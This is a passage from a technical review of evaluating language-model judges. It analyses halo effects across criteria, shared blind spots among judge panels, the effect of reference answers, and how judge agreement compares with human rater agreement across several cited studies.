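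Averaging may reconcile the two results. If the correlations compare models' average scores, most of the random variation in single verdicts would cancel out. When the researchers converted GPT-4o-mini's verdicts into ratings of the models, the criteria explained nearly all the variation. The researchers also recorded unreadable verdicts as ties, which may have weakened the link between criterion scores and overall verdicts. The 0.93 correlation is therefore stronger evidence that the five criteria rank models almost identically than that a judge gives an individual answer the same score on every criterion.

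### A panel that tracked overall quality

*Systematic assessment of text summarization methods for biomedical literature* (Baumgärtel, Bono and colleagues, 2026) compared a panel's criterion scores with those of experts. Three judges from Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral scored 80 summaries for coherence, fluency, relevance and consistency with the source, and the panel's score was the median of the three. Eight experts rated the same summaries.

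The panel's scores on each criterion correlated almost as strongly with the experts' scores on the other criteria (average rho 0.85) as with their scores on the same criterion (0.87). The panel's fluency scores, for example, predicted the experts' scores for relevance about as well as those for fluency. Baumgärtel and colleagues conclude that the judges measured a single signal of overall quality and warn against reading much into the separate scores.

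The choice of summaries could produce much of this result even if the judges treated each criterion separately. The researchers chose the two best and two worst systems in their benchmark, and each system wrote 20 summaries. The experts gave the two best systems almost identical scores and rated them far above the two worst on every criterion.

Differences between systems can by themselves produce a high correlation between criteria. Suppose that on every criterion the 40 summaries from the two best systems rank highest, the next system's 20 come below them, and the worst system's 20 come last. Suppose also that the order within each group is random and independent across criteria. Differences between the groups then account for 36,000 of the 42,660 units of squared variation in the ranks, so the expected rho between any two criteria is that fraction, or 0.84.

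That is very close to the 0.85 in the study. Real scores would overlap more between systems and be less random within them, but the calculation shows that the small gap between 0.87 and 0.85 is weak evidence of a halo effect. It would be useful to compare the correlation between the experts' ratings on different criteria. If that correlation was also very high, the panel had little chance to show that it could tell the criteria apart.

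The experts did give different average scores on some criteria. One of the weak systems averaged 3.67 for fluency but only 1.54 for relevance. A rank correlation across all 80 summaries largely hides such differences. Baumgärtel and colleagues also found much lower agreement between judges and experts among summaries from the same system, where large differences in quality between systems no longer raise the agreement.

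### Judges that kept the criteria apart

Haldar and colleagues found almost the opposite in their study of news summaries. Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5 scored 1,600 summaries from SummEval, an established set of human ratings, on the same four criteria as the biomedical panel. The researchers then calculated Krippendorff's alpha between each pair of criteria, treating a judge's scores on the two criteria as if they came from two raters. A high alpha means the judge gave similar scores on both.

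| Who scored the summaries | Average alpha between criteria | Coherence and relevance | Consistency and fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0.05 | 0.52 | 0.43 |
| Crowd workers | 0.45 | 0.36 to 0.57 | 0.36 to 0.57 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.10 | Below 0.53 | −0.42 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 0.06 | 0.23 to 0.28 | −0.30 to 0.04 |

By this measure, the judges separated the criteria about as sharply as the experts and much more sharply than the crowd workers, whose scores came close to one general rating repeated four times. But the judges separated them differently from the experts. Gemma's coherence and fluency scores were the most alike, with an alpha of 0.53, while the experts' scores on those two criteria had an alpha of −0.17.

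A low alpha doesn't necessarily mean that a judge distinguishes between criteria, because alpha also falls when two sets of scores follow the same order at different levels. This probably affected the SummEval figures. The median expert rating for fluency was 5 for 86% of the summaries, while both judges gave much lower scores for fluency and high scores for consistency. The low alpha between fluency and consistency may therefore be partly due to the judges scoring fluency more harshly.

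Haldar and colleagues also examined the judges' internal activity, which gives evidence that doesn't depend on the level of the scores. They used sparse autoencoders, tools that break a model's activity into many separate features, to find features that distinguished summaries experts rated highly from those they rated poorly. When they repeated the search on two halves of the summaries, the halves shared 86% of these features in Gemma and 83% in Qwen for the same criterion. For different criteria, the overlap was 62% in Gemma and 40% in Qwen.

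This suggests that the judges represented the criteria differently, although some features were shared by several criteria. It doesn't show that the judges used these features when choosing a score.

### Why the studies reached different results

The prompt format is one possible explanation. Haldar and colleagues used a separate prompt for each criterion, so a judge's coherence score wasn't in the prompt when it scored fluency. The Arena-Hard Auto judges gave all their scores in one response, and the biomedical panel apparently did too, so earlier answers could influence later ones, as in *LLMAdBench*.

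Feuer and colleagues tested part of this explanation by having judges score one criterion at a time. The scores changed considerably, but the ranking of the models stayed the same. Scoring the criteria together therefore probably isn't the main reason they rank models so similarly.

Asking about each attribute in a separate prompt doesn't guarantee independent judgments either. Cao and colleagues did this, and judges' views on correctness were still closely tied to their overall choices. A judge reads the whole answer each time and can form the same general impression.

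The outputs also differed. Almost any two criteria correlate when a collection consists of very good and very bad summaries, but including some fluent, inaccurate ones gives judges a chance to rate fluency and accuracy differently. The different measures add to the contrast. The SummEval judges might look much less discerning if measured by rank correlation, and the biomedical panel might look somewhat more discerning if measured by alpha.

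The choice of raters also matters. SummEval's experts and crowd workers rated the same summaries on the same criteria under the same instructions, but only the crowd workers gave similar scores across all the criteria. Model judges may differ in the same way, and neither of the two judges in that study was used in the other two studies.

A direct test would have the same judges score the same outputs twice, once with a separate prompt for each criterion and once with all the criteria in one prompt. The outputs should include some that are good on one criterion and bad on another, such as a well-written summary with a wrong date. If changing only the date lowers the fluency score, or improving only the style raises the accuracy score, one criterion is affecting the judge's score on another.

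## Judging factual accuracy with and without a reference

Scoring accuracy separately from style doesn't help if the judge can't detect a wrong date. Judges without a reference often accept the same false claims, so their agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems.

### How a judge checks a claim

Suppose a judge has to decide whether the film *Pacific Rim* came out on July 14, 2013. Without a reference, it has only the claim and what it learned in training. If its training covered the release date well, it can reject the claim, because the real date was July 12. Otherwise it can only assess whether the claim is plausible, and a date two days off is plausible. Its verdict then depends on its general tendency to accept or reject claims and on the wording of the prompt.

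With a reference, the judge finds the relevant passage and compares it with the claim. If the reference gives July 12 and the claim gives July 14, the judge can reject the claim even if it learned nothing about the film in training.

Different models probably miss many of the same errors because they were trained on much of the same text. A fact that is rare in one model's training data is usually rare in another's, and a false detail that one model rates as plausible will usually be rated as plausible by the others. A reference largely removes this shared cause of error by putting the fact needed to check the answer in every judge's prompt.

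### Two measures of shared misses

In *JuryProbe*, Zhou and Lin (2026) measured how often judges miss the same errors. They gave a panel claims known to be false and counted a miss whenever a judge accepted one as true.

Their first measure is the correlation of misses. For each judge, they recorded 1 for every false claim it accepted and 0 for every false claim it rejected. They then calculated the Pearson correlation between each pair of judges and averaged over the pairs. The correlation would be about 0 for independent judges and 1 for judges that missed exactly the same claims.

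Their other measure, false-consensus lift, shows how much this matters for unanimous verdicts:

lift = share of false claims that all judges accept / product of the judges' miss rates

Suppose three judges each miss 30% of false claims. If their misses were independent, all three would approve 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 2.7% of false claims, or 27 in every 1,000. If all three actually approve 81 in every 1,000, the lift (the observed rate divided by the rate expected under independence) is 3.

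If two judges each miss 30% of errors and their misses have a correlation of 0.4, both miss the same error 17.4% of the time (0.09 + 0.4 × 0.21), compared with 9% if their misses were independent. When one judge misses an error, the other also misses it 58% of the time.

Lift is hard to compare across sets of claims because its maximum depends on the judges' miss rates. The maximum is about 11 for three judges that each miss 30% of errors and 400 for three that each miss 5%.

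### Three judges and 600 altered claims

Zhou and Lin started from correct claims in FEVER, a collection of short statements checked against Wikipedia. They changed a number in 300 of them and swapped a name for a plausible alternative in another 300. Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 12B each judged the claims "true" or "false" from the claim alone.

| | Altered numbers | Altered names |
|---|---|---|
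| Correlation of misses, all 300 claims | 0.402 | 0.368 |
| Claims that GPT-4o rejected | 214 | 286 |
| Share of these that all three judges accepted | 15.9% | 3.1% |
| Share expected from independent errors | 5.1% | 0.17% |
| Lift | 3.13 | 18.13 |

The lifts cover only the claims that GPT-4o rejected, because Zhou and Lin wanted to leave out errors that even a stronger model would miss. Over all 300 claims, the lifts were 2.69 and 13.19.

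The rate of unanimous misses is at least as important as the lift, because a few claims can produce a large lift. The lift of 18 comes from nine claims, compared with 34 for the lift of 3. In another set, where the researchers had altered attributes, a single unanimous miss produced a lift of 55.

Some of the correlation arises because some claims are harder for every model. The three judges unanimously accepted 28% of the altered numbers that GPT-4o failed to reject and 16% of those it rejected. Excluding the claims GPT-4o missed can't remove all such differences in difficulty. Whatever the cause of the correlation, unanimous approval is weaker evidence than it would be if the judges' errors were independent.

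How far the panel's approval can be trusted depends on how many correct claims the judges accept. When Zhou and Lin tested the panel on held-out claims, all three judges accepted 20.1% of the claims with altered numbers and 27.3% of the unaltered ones. If half the claims were false, a "true" verdict would be right about 58% of the time, whether unanimous or by majority, so requiring unanimity would make the panel accept fewer claims without making its approval more trustworthy. Unanimity did help with altered names, where the same calculation gives 92% for a unanimous "true" and 84% for a majority.

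### The same judges with references

Zhou and Lin then gave the same judges a trusted reference with each claim. The judges no longer unanimously accepted any false claim in either set, and their majority verdict was correct on every claim, altered or not.

Zhou and Lin acknowledge that this was an easy test. The references directly contradicted the altered detail, and in the published examples they were the same sentence with the correct number or name, so the judges mostly just had to spot the difference.

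A harder test used 190 false claims from SciFact, a set of scientific claims paired with published abstracts. One was that a protein promoted tumours through a certain mechanism, when the evidence showed that losing the protein did so. Without references, the three judges unanimously accepted 10 of the 190 claims. With the full abstracts, there were none that all three accepted, although a sample of this size can't rule out a true rate of up to about 2%. Individual judges still accepted between 2% and 6%, and the correlation between their misses fell from 0.31 to 0.11.

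Without references, a panel of larger models (Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen 2.5 72B and Gemma 2 27B) unanimously accepted 21 of the same 190 false claims, compared with 10 for the small panel. The larger models were better at recognising correct claims, with a majority accepting 73% of them compared with 59% for the small panel, but their misses were also more highly correlated. The difference between 10 and 21 is uncertain with so few claims, but there is no sign that size alone makes unanimous approval safe.

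Because references can be expensive to obtain, Zhou and Lin compared several ways of deciding which claims to check against one. These are the results for altered numbers:

| Claims checked against a reference | False claims accepted | Correct claims accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.7% | 58.1% |
| Those on which the judges disagree | 20.1% | 76.2% |
| Those that a majority accepts | 0% | 58.1% |
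| All | 0% | 100% |

If only the claims the judges disagree on are checked, every unanimous error is missed. Checking the claims that a majority accepts catches those errors and takes about half as many checks as verifying every claim, but it can't recover correct claims that the panel wrongly rejected.

*JuryProbe* recommends checking accepted claims against references when a panel's correlation of misses is above 0.15, its lift is above 1.5 and a statistical test indicates that the unanimous misses are unlikely to be due to chance. This rule only determines whether to use references, and the improvement in the verdicts comes from the references.

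### Poor references and the wrong kind of error

Trusted references are often unavailable, so Zhou and Lin repeated the SciFact test with a simple keyword search. For each claim that the small panel accepted, the search supplied three sentences from the abstracts. It found some of the relevant evidence for only 44% of the false claims. Even so, false acceptances fell from 21.1% to 2.1%, about as low as with the correct abstracts.

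However, the panel also accepted far fewer correct claims, 32.6% instead of 59.5%. When given the correct abstracts, it accepted 50.5%. The judges seem to have rejected many claims because the retrieved sentences didn't support them, whether or not the claims were true. When the search found none of the evidence against a false claim, the panel still accepted the claim only 4.7% of the time, which is hard to explain if the judges were identifying the errors. A low rate of false acceptance may therefore show only that the judges reject whatever they can't confirm.

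Zhou and Lin also tested claims that contradicted themselves, as a control. A judge needs no outside knowledge to reject such a claim, so judges have less reason to miss the same ones. The correlation between their misses was only 0.08, and when judging without references, the majority accepted just 1.3% of the false claims.

Giving the judges a reference for every claim raised that figure to 13.8%. The prompt with references asked whether the claim was consistent with the reference, which may have made the judges less likely to notice contradictions within the claim itself. References still improved the verdicts overall, because the judges accepted all the correct claims, up from 55% without references.

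### Recent judges with a source or a search tool

The judges in *JuryProbe* were fairly old open models, and stronger ones have learned more facts. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) tested whether a stronger judge still needs the source in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 each judged 1,100 claims that people had labelled as supported or unsupported by a document, once with the document and once without it.

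Kumar and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of bad claims a judge flags and the share of good claims it leaves alone, so guessing scores 0.5. The three judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the document and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. Having the document made much more difference than the choice of judge, even though the most expensive judge cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest.

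These figures probably overstate how much a strong judge needs a source to tell true claims from false ones. The labels recorded whether a particular document supported each claim, which a judge can't know without seeing the document. A true claim that the document doesn't mention counts as unsupported, so the test is better evidence of whether judges can tell if a source supports a claim than of whether they can tell if the claim is true.

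It also matters whether a judge tends to accept or reject claims it can't check. In *JuryProbe*, the judges accepted many false claims. When Kumar and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to find errors in news summaries without giving it the articles, it flagged 93% of the incorrect sentences but also 80% of the correct ones. With the articles, it flagged only 31% of the correct sentences. Judges that share a tendency to flag correct sentences will also agree with each other.

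The choice of judge may matter less once the source is in the prompt. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) gave eight judges 624 claims with the web pages cited for them. The judges' scores for factual support were too close to separate statistically, despite large differences in cost. However, the benchmark's reference labels came from a panel of six model judges, so any error the panel shared would have counted as correct.

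A search tool could supply the missing source, but the accuracy of current models still depends heavily on what they find and how they use it. In *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026), GPT-5.6 Luna without search correctly answered only 24 of 103 questions about facts the researchers chose because models were unlikely to know them. The paper tests question answering rather than judging, but a judge verifying the same facts from memory would have much the same gap in its knowledge. The paper also examines why models with search fail to use available evidence, including cases where they never open a page from the results.

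For obscure subjects, there may be no reference to check claims against. *LLMPEDIA* (2026) checked about 20,000 claims from encyclopedia articles that language models had written from memory. As the topics became more obscure, the share of claims confirmed fell from 94% to 56%, while the share found false stayed below 2%. Most of the remaining claims were unverifiable. Judges could agree perfectly that such claims lack support, but their agreement would not show whether the claims are true.

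A model may not stick to a source even when the source is in its prompt. *GauntletScore* (2026) cites an October 2026 test in which the latest models from Google, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic had hallucination rates of 6.5% to 19.2% when summarising a supplied document. Judging a claim differs from writing a summary, but it also requires the model to keep to the supplied text.

### When the reference and the judge's knowledge conflict

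Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, tested whether judges follow a reference that contradicts what they learned. They replaced the correct reference answer to a question with a different one, and told the judge to grade candidate answers against the reference provided. An answer that matched the new reference should have passed, even if it was factually wrong.

Many judges failed this test. On science questions with a randomly chosen replacement, accuracy fell from 96.0% to 36.2% for Llama 3.3 70B and from 98.5% to 49.8% for GPT-4o. In most of the errors, the judge rejected an answer that matched the new reference. The drop almost disappeared when the replacement was the answer the judge would have given, which suggests that the judges could follow the instructions but prioritized their own knowledge.

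Lee and colleagues describe this as a fundamental limitation that persists in larger models, but their results for newer models are more encouraging. GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 percentage points. Qwen 3 30B fell to 49.3% on the science questions, while the version that reasons before answering fell only to 85.2%. Random replacements are also an extreme test because they can be absurd, and plausible replacements usually caused much smaller drops.

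Even when every prompt includes a correct reference, several judges on a panel might reject an up-to-date answer if all the models learned the same outdated fact.

Asking the judge to write its own reference can cause a similar problem. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 graded mathematics much better after solving each problem first. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) found that this kind of method helps when the judge's answer is right but makes its verdicts worse when that answer is wrong, because the judge then penalises correct responses.

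A correct reference answer can also mislead a judge if it is only one of many acceptable answers. When Kumar and colleagues added a human-written summary to the news article, Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 70% of the correct sentences, up from 31% with the article alone. It apparently treated facts missing from the summary as errors, even though the article supported them. On questions with a single correct answer, though, a reference answer gave higher balanced accuracy than the source material (0.92 versus 0.85).

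The results from LongJudgeBench fit this distinction. Chen and colleagues found that when judges checked whether a final answer was correct, a reference raised their average accuracy across eight set-ups from 55% to 82%. When judges compared the insight in medical reviews, their accuracy in the published figures averaged 52% without a reference and 50% with one.

Judges can also differ over how much evidence is enough, as Cochran's two judges probably did when they scored groundedness. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), judges received identical evidence for each claim. A judge with 27 billion parameters answered "not enough information" on 59 of 105 claims that human annotators considered supported. In one case, it required evidence for specific names in the claim, while the annotators and a smaller judge accepted evidence that described the right event.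 The prompt asked for evidence of the whole claim, so the larger judge was following it more literally.

### Higher agreement without the correct answer

If references can expose differences between judges, removing the references may raise agreement. Agreement was higher without references in *AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026), which tests judges on plans for using software tools. Each plan is the sequence of tool calls a model would make, given a request and a list of available tools. Six judges gave each plan 0, 0.5 or 1 for its choice of tools, the structure of its inputs, the order of its calls and its coverage of the request. They did so both with and without the correct sequence of calls in the prompt.

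| | With the correct calls | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Average agreement between two judges | 79.1% | 92.6% |
| Average kappa | 0.42 | 0.56 |

Verma and colleagues say the judges agreed more without the correct calls because of "verdict compression", meaning that the judges gave nearly everything the same score. The judges had instructions to give full marks unless they saw a clear violation.

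The kappas support this explanation only in part. Solving the kappa formula for the agreement expected by chance gives roughly 64% with the correct calls and 83% without them, so the scores did become more lopsided. But kappa also rose, which means the judges agreed more even after correcting for how often they gave full marks.

The instruction to default to full marks can't fully explain the difference either, because it was in both prompts, though its wording was slightly stronger in the one without the correct calls. More likely, the judges had fewer reasons to depart from the default when they couldn't see what was missing from a plan. Verma and colleagues tried a default of 0.5 instead, but measured its effect on accuracy, not on agreement between judges.

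Showing the judges the correct calls also created a new source of disagreement, because some treated a harmless change in the order of the calls as an error and others didn't. A program scored every plan against the correct calls. The six judges' scores for order matched the program's 64% to 86% of the time when they saw the correct calls, and 79% to 81% of the time when they didn't.

Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with the program less when it was given the correct calls. On difficult requests in one test, agreement fell from 84.6% to 78.9%, and it was also 78.9% when the researchers supplied the correct calls for a different request. Having a reference seems to have changed the model's scoring more than the reference's content did. A judge that agrees less with the program when given a reference is therefore not always judging more carefully.

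The program itself is an imperfect standard. In a sample of difficult cases, a human annotator agreed with 92.7% of its scores overall, but with only 82.5% of its scores for input structure, where the program penalised some extra inputs that the tools allowed.

The program gave Llama 3.3 70B's plans on difficult requests an average score of 84.5%. A judge that gave every plan full marks without reading it would therefore have had about 84.5% agreement with the program. The six real judges had between 83.3% and 84.6% agreement when they were not given the correct calls. On the other four models' plans, they did better than automatic full marks by only about 1 to 8 percentage points.

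Judges can thus agree closely on an objective criterion while detecting very few errors. Kappa can also be high in this case, because judges that miss the same errors and notice the same obvious ones can agree well beyond chance.

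## Whether judges that agree with each other also agree with people

Because judges can share errors, researchers often check a panel against human ratings. A low correlation between judges and people, such as 0.4, is hard to interpret by itself because the people may correlate with each other no better. Interpreting a panel therefore requires measuring how well the judges agree with each other, how well they agree with people, and how well the people agree with each other.

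### How the three figures fit together

Suppose that judges and people all measure the same quality and differ only through independent random errors. A standard result from test theory then gives the correlation to expect between a judge and a person:

judge–human = √(judge–judge × human–human)

If judges correlate with each other at 0.64 and people correlate with each other at 0.36, a judge and a person should correlate at 0.48. The judges would agree with each other more than with people only because the human ratings are noisier. A correlation well below 0.48 would suggest that one group shares a standard or an error that the other doesn't.

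In *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark for grammar and translation in many languages, the three judges agreed with each other somewhat more than with people. Pairs of judges correlated at about 0.83, and a judge and a person at about 0.65. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.82 for the judges and 0.69 for the three human annotators. If the annotators' correlation with each other was close to their alpha, the formula would give a correlation of about 0.76 between a judge and a person, so noise explains some of the gap but probably not all of it.

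### Five judges and three people rating answers in Indian languages

Mukherjee and colleagues measured all three figures on the same answers. Five judges (DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4, Grok-4, Mistral Large 3 and Llama 3.3 70B) and three people rated 1,182 answers to questions about health, finance and everyday life in eight Indian languages. They rated task quality (whether the answer met the task's verifiable requirements), linguistic acceptability and hallucinations. The table gives the average Pearson correlation between two raters, and its last column gives the value expected from the formula above.

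| Criterion | Judge–judge | Judge–human | Human–human | Expected judge–human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 0.530 | 0.418 | 0.474 | 0.50 |
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.356 | 0.207 | 0.357 | 0.36 |
| Hallucinations | 0.349 | 0.239 | 0.364 | 0.36 |

On linguistic acceptability, the judges agreed with each other as well as the people did, but they agreed with people only 58% as well as people agreed with each other. That figure was 66% for hallucinations and 88% for task quality. The judges also used a narrower range of scores than the people, but this doesn't explain the gap, because they put the answers in a different order. Rank correlations, which depend only on order, were within 0.02 of the Pearson correlations.

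The results for hallucinations look much more like those for linguistic acceptability than those for task quality, even though whether an answer contains an invented claim is a matter of fact. This is probably because raters can often check a task's requirements against the answer itself, but need outside knowledge to spot an invented claim. The human raters didn't agree much about hallucinations either, so they may have lacked that knowledge too. The study didn't test this explanation, and it classes only one criterion as objective, so something else about task quality could account for the difference.

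Judges correlated more strongly with each other than with humans in all three subject areas, but the gap varied greatly by language. It was 0.227 in Bengali and only 0.005 in Telugu.

Mukherjee and colleagues found even lower agreement with people on a second set of answers, which gave health advice in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam. Averaged over four criteria, the ratings of 14 judges correlated with each other at 0.180 and with the human ratings at 0.093. When the judges chose the better of two answers, their kappa was 0.445 with each other and 0.128 with people.

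There is no figure for how well the annotators agreed with each other on this second set, because the data pool the ratings of 15 annotators without recording who gave which. Very noisy ratings could have produced some of the gap, but by the formula, noise alone would explain all of it only if the annotators' agreement with each other was about 0.05 or less, which is barely above chance.

### Averaged ratings are an easier target

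Many studies measure how well a judge agrees with the average of several people, then compare that with how well two individual people agree. This favours the judge, because averaging partly cancels the people's random errors. When Mukherjee and colleagues used the average of all three people's task-quality scores, the judges' correlation with people rose from 0.418 to 0.519. This made the judges appear to do better than the people, whose correlation with each other was 0.474.

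The size of the increase is predictable. If a judge correlates at c with individual people, and the people correlate at r with each other, the judge's correlation with the average of k people is

c × √(k / (1 + (k − 1) × r))

With c = 0.418, r = 0.474 and k = 3, this gives 0.519, exactly the figure in the study.

To compare judges fairly with people, Mukherjee and colleagues held out one person at a time and compared both that person and each judge with the average of the other two people. They report the results as angles, which convert to correlations of about 0.49 for the judges and 0.55 for the held-out person. The best single judge did slightly better than the held-out person on task quality, but no judge came close on the other two criteria.

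*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) made the same kind of comparison for ratings of code summaries, descriptions of code changes, and code readability. In all three cases, the best judge from the original study agreed less with the human ratings overall than a held-out human rater did. Three newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, did not do consistently better.

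He and colleagues also examined a second source of unfair comparisons, which is selecting items because people disagreed about them. This selection ensures low agreement among people but does not depend on the judge's ratings, so it can make a judge seem to outperform people on the disputed items. To test this, they put a held-out person in the judge's place and used the remaining people's ratings to determine which items counted as disputed. On disputed code summaries, the held-out person showed the same apparent advantage as GPT-4-turbo in rating whether the content was adequate.

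Some judges do well even in a fairer comparison. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) compared judges' scores on three criteria with labels combined from five experts. On each criterion, the kappas (0.77 to 0.84) were within the range between pairs of experts. Using combined labels favoured the judges, but their kappas with individual experts (0.66 to 0.88) were also close to those between experts (0.62 to 0.91).

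### Clinicians and judges in Rwanda

Williams, Rutunda and colleagues (2026), in *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge*, found a much larger gap. Five language models and a group of clinicians answered questions from community health workers. Five judges and six Rwandan clinicians from outside that group then scored each answer from 1 to 5 on 11 criteria, including agreement with medical consensus, possible harm and understanding of the local context.

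| Average over pairs of raters | Judge–judge | Judge–human | Human–human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic-weighted kappa | 0.53 | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| Kendall's tau-b | 0.51 | 0.24 | 0.37 |

As a rough estimate, the formula gives 0.41 for kappa and 0.43 for tau-b, nearly twice the observed agreement between judges and humans. Kappa was low partly because GPT-5 was much harsher than the clinicians and Gemini 2.5 Pro was much more lenient. These differences in strictness can't explain the low tau-b, which depends only on how the scores are ordered.

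Whether the judges agreed with each other more than the clinicians did depends on the statistic. They did by kappa, but Krippendorff's alpha was higher for the clinicians (0.55) than for the judges (0.50). Williams and colleagues attribute this to judges that differed from the rest, and leaving out Gemini raised the judges' alpha by 0.04. Averaging kappa over pairs of raters also counts every pair equally, however few answers the two had in common, while alpha pools all the ratings. By both statistics, agreement was lower between clinicians and judges than within each group. Alpha for all 11 raters together was 0.37.

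The human figures also need care because the clinicians' ratings weren't fully independent. Two clinicians scored each answer separately, then met to resolve any difference of more than one point, so their agreement was probably lower before they met.

Nearly all the judges gave every answer a perfect score for avoiding demographic bias, but the clinicians found some bias. Williams and colleagues consider this a failure of the judges.

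The clinicians' odds of giving a higher rating were 2.65 times as high for answers written by clinicians, a stronger preference than any judge showed for answers from its own model family. This could be favouritism, or the clinicians may have recognised good local practice that the judges missed. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that they had no objective standard of correctness, so in some disagreements the judge may be right and the clinicians wrong.

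### Human labels that people also fail to match

Judges can agree with each other more than with human labels just because the labels are noisy. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) provides enough data to examine this on seven sets of texts rated on ordered scales. The judges were GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Jev, a classifier that returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text.

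The table shows quadratic-weighted kappas, averaged over criteria. The labels are rounded averages of the human ratings. The last column compares each person with the rounded average of the others.

| Texts | Judge–judge | Judge–label | Person–others |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELLIPSE (learners' essays) | 0.38 | 0.18 | 0.50 |
| FED-Turn (single chatbot replies) | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| FED-Dialogue (whole conversations) | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
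| HelpSteer2 (assistants' replies) | 0.66 | 0.31 | Not available |
| LFQA (long answers to questions) | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| USR-TC (replies about a topic) | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| USR-PC (replies in a persona) | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.52 |

The judges agreed with each other more than with the labels on all seven sets. This is not clear evidence against them, because on four of the six sets where a comparison is possible, they matched the labels better than one person matched the others (last column). The comparison slightly favours the judges, since each label averages one more rating than the target used for the person, but it shows that the judges' agreement with people was not unusually low on most of these sets.

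Rao and Callison-Burch also looked at whether the judges made the same mistakes. They took the 12 errors Jev was most confident about in each set, 84 in all, and checked the other three judges' verdicts on the same items. Of those 252 verdicts, 242 (96%) matched Jev's wrong answer. If the judges had erred independently, about 50% would have matched, even allowing for how often each judge tended to give that answer.

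Some of these shared errors may not be errors. Of the 72 from sets with several human raters, 62 were on items the raters disagreed about, so the judges' answer may have been reasonable. This can't explain the other 10, on which the raters were unanimous.

### Replies to users showing signs of psychosis

Judges can agree with people more than with each other. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury*, Reese and colleagues had three judges and two people answer seven yes-or-no questions about each of 64 replies. The kappas between pairs of judges were 0.51, 0.58 and 0.70. The kappas between each judge and the human consensus were slightly higher, at 0.56, 0.68 and 0.75, and the kappa between the two people was 0.80.

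These figures are no evidence that the judges shared a standard that the people lacked. They somewhat favor the judges, because the two people discussed their disagreements and settled on a consensus, which should be less noisy than one person's ratings. The people had guidance from clinicians but no clinical training, so the study doesn't show that the judges would agree with clinicians.

The majority verdict of the three judges had a kappa of 0.74 with the human consensus overall, but kappa ranged from 0.34 to 0.97 across criteria. Agreement was highest on whether a reply failed to suggest professional help, which is easy to check from the text, and lowest on whether it embellished the user's delusion, which the paper describes as relatively abstract. The humans' agreement with each other, 0.80, is a single figure for all seven criteria, so it doesn't show whether people also found embellishment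 hard to recognise.

### When a gap counts against the judges

A gap between judges' and people's ratings is good evidence against the judges if the comparison is fair and the people were qualified, rated independently and agreed closely. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine annotators rated 300 responses, and the average correlation between pairs of annotators was 0.967. Random variation among these annotators would probably not explain a large gap between their ratings and the judges'.

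The essays in ELLIPSE come close to meeting these conditions. The human raters agreed with each other moderately well (0.50), but the judges' agreement with the labels was only 0.18. In the labels, 36.3% of scores are in the top two levels, partly because half-way averages round up, while none of the four judges put more than 4.2% of its scores there. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that the raters followed conventions that the judges' instructions didn't mention.

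Noise in the essay labels can't explain the low agreement. In one set-up, Decider, a second classifier that Rao and Callison-Burch tested, matched 51.0% of the labels exactly. A person matched 51.4%, and the four judges matched 13% to 30%. The judges may still have followed their written instructions, in which case the wording of the criteria needs correcting and adding similar judges would not help.

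Errors that all run in the same direction are further evidence that judges and people apply different standards. *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation* (Pakull, Warmer and colleagues, 2026) compared six judges with experts on German hospital texts. For summaries of medical reports, the judges' scores differed most from the experts' on succinctness, by an average of 1.05 to 1.40 points on a five-point scale. The judge that Pakull and colleagues examined most closely rated nearly every summary as more succinct than the experts did.

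Their most striking claim is that judges and experts disagreed most where the experts were unanimous, which would be the worst kind of disagreement. The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds, because their measure of how far the judges' and experts' score distributions diverge penalises any deviation more heavily when all the experts gave the same score. By contrast, the average distance between the judges' scores and the experts' median fell modestly as expert agreement rose.

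Pakull and colleagues also calculated how often the results would change if a judge replaced the experts. The score would change on 57.2% of ratings, and the winner would change in 41.7% of comparisons between two discharge summaries. Judges are clearly not interchangeable with these experts, but a second group of experts would also have changed some of the results. Unless we know how many, it's hard to say how much of the change is due to the judge.

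### When a gap counts against the human standard

Human ratings are a weak standard if the raters often disagree with each other, rate something other than the named criterion, or have instructions that leave an important question open. Disagreement among raters is the easiest of these problems to detect. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), human–human and judge–human agreement were both highest on an image task with a definite target and lower on two open-ended tasks. When both kinds of agreement drop, the task is more likely to be the cause than the judge.

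A single human rating can be very noisy even when the average of many is not. *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026) used 80 people's ratings of language learners' fluency. The average of all 80 was almost free of random error, but a single rater's scores correlated with it at only 0.62. A judge that reproduced the average perfectly would therefore correlate at about 0.62 with a typical rater.

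People can also rate something other than the criterion they were given. On the long answers in LFQA, Rao and Callison-Burch matched 68.1% of the human labels knowing only whether ChatGPT or a Reddit user had written the answer. None of their judges did significantly better or worse than that. In HelpSteer2, the human ratings for correctness correlated at 0.94 with those for overall helpfulness, so they contain little separate information about correctness.

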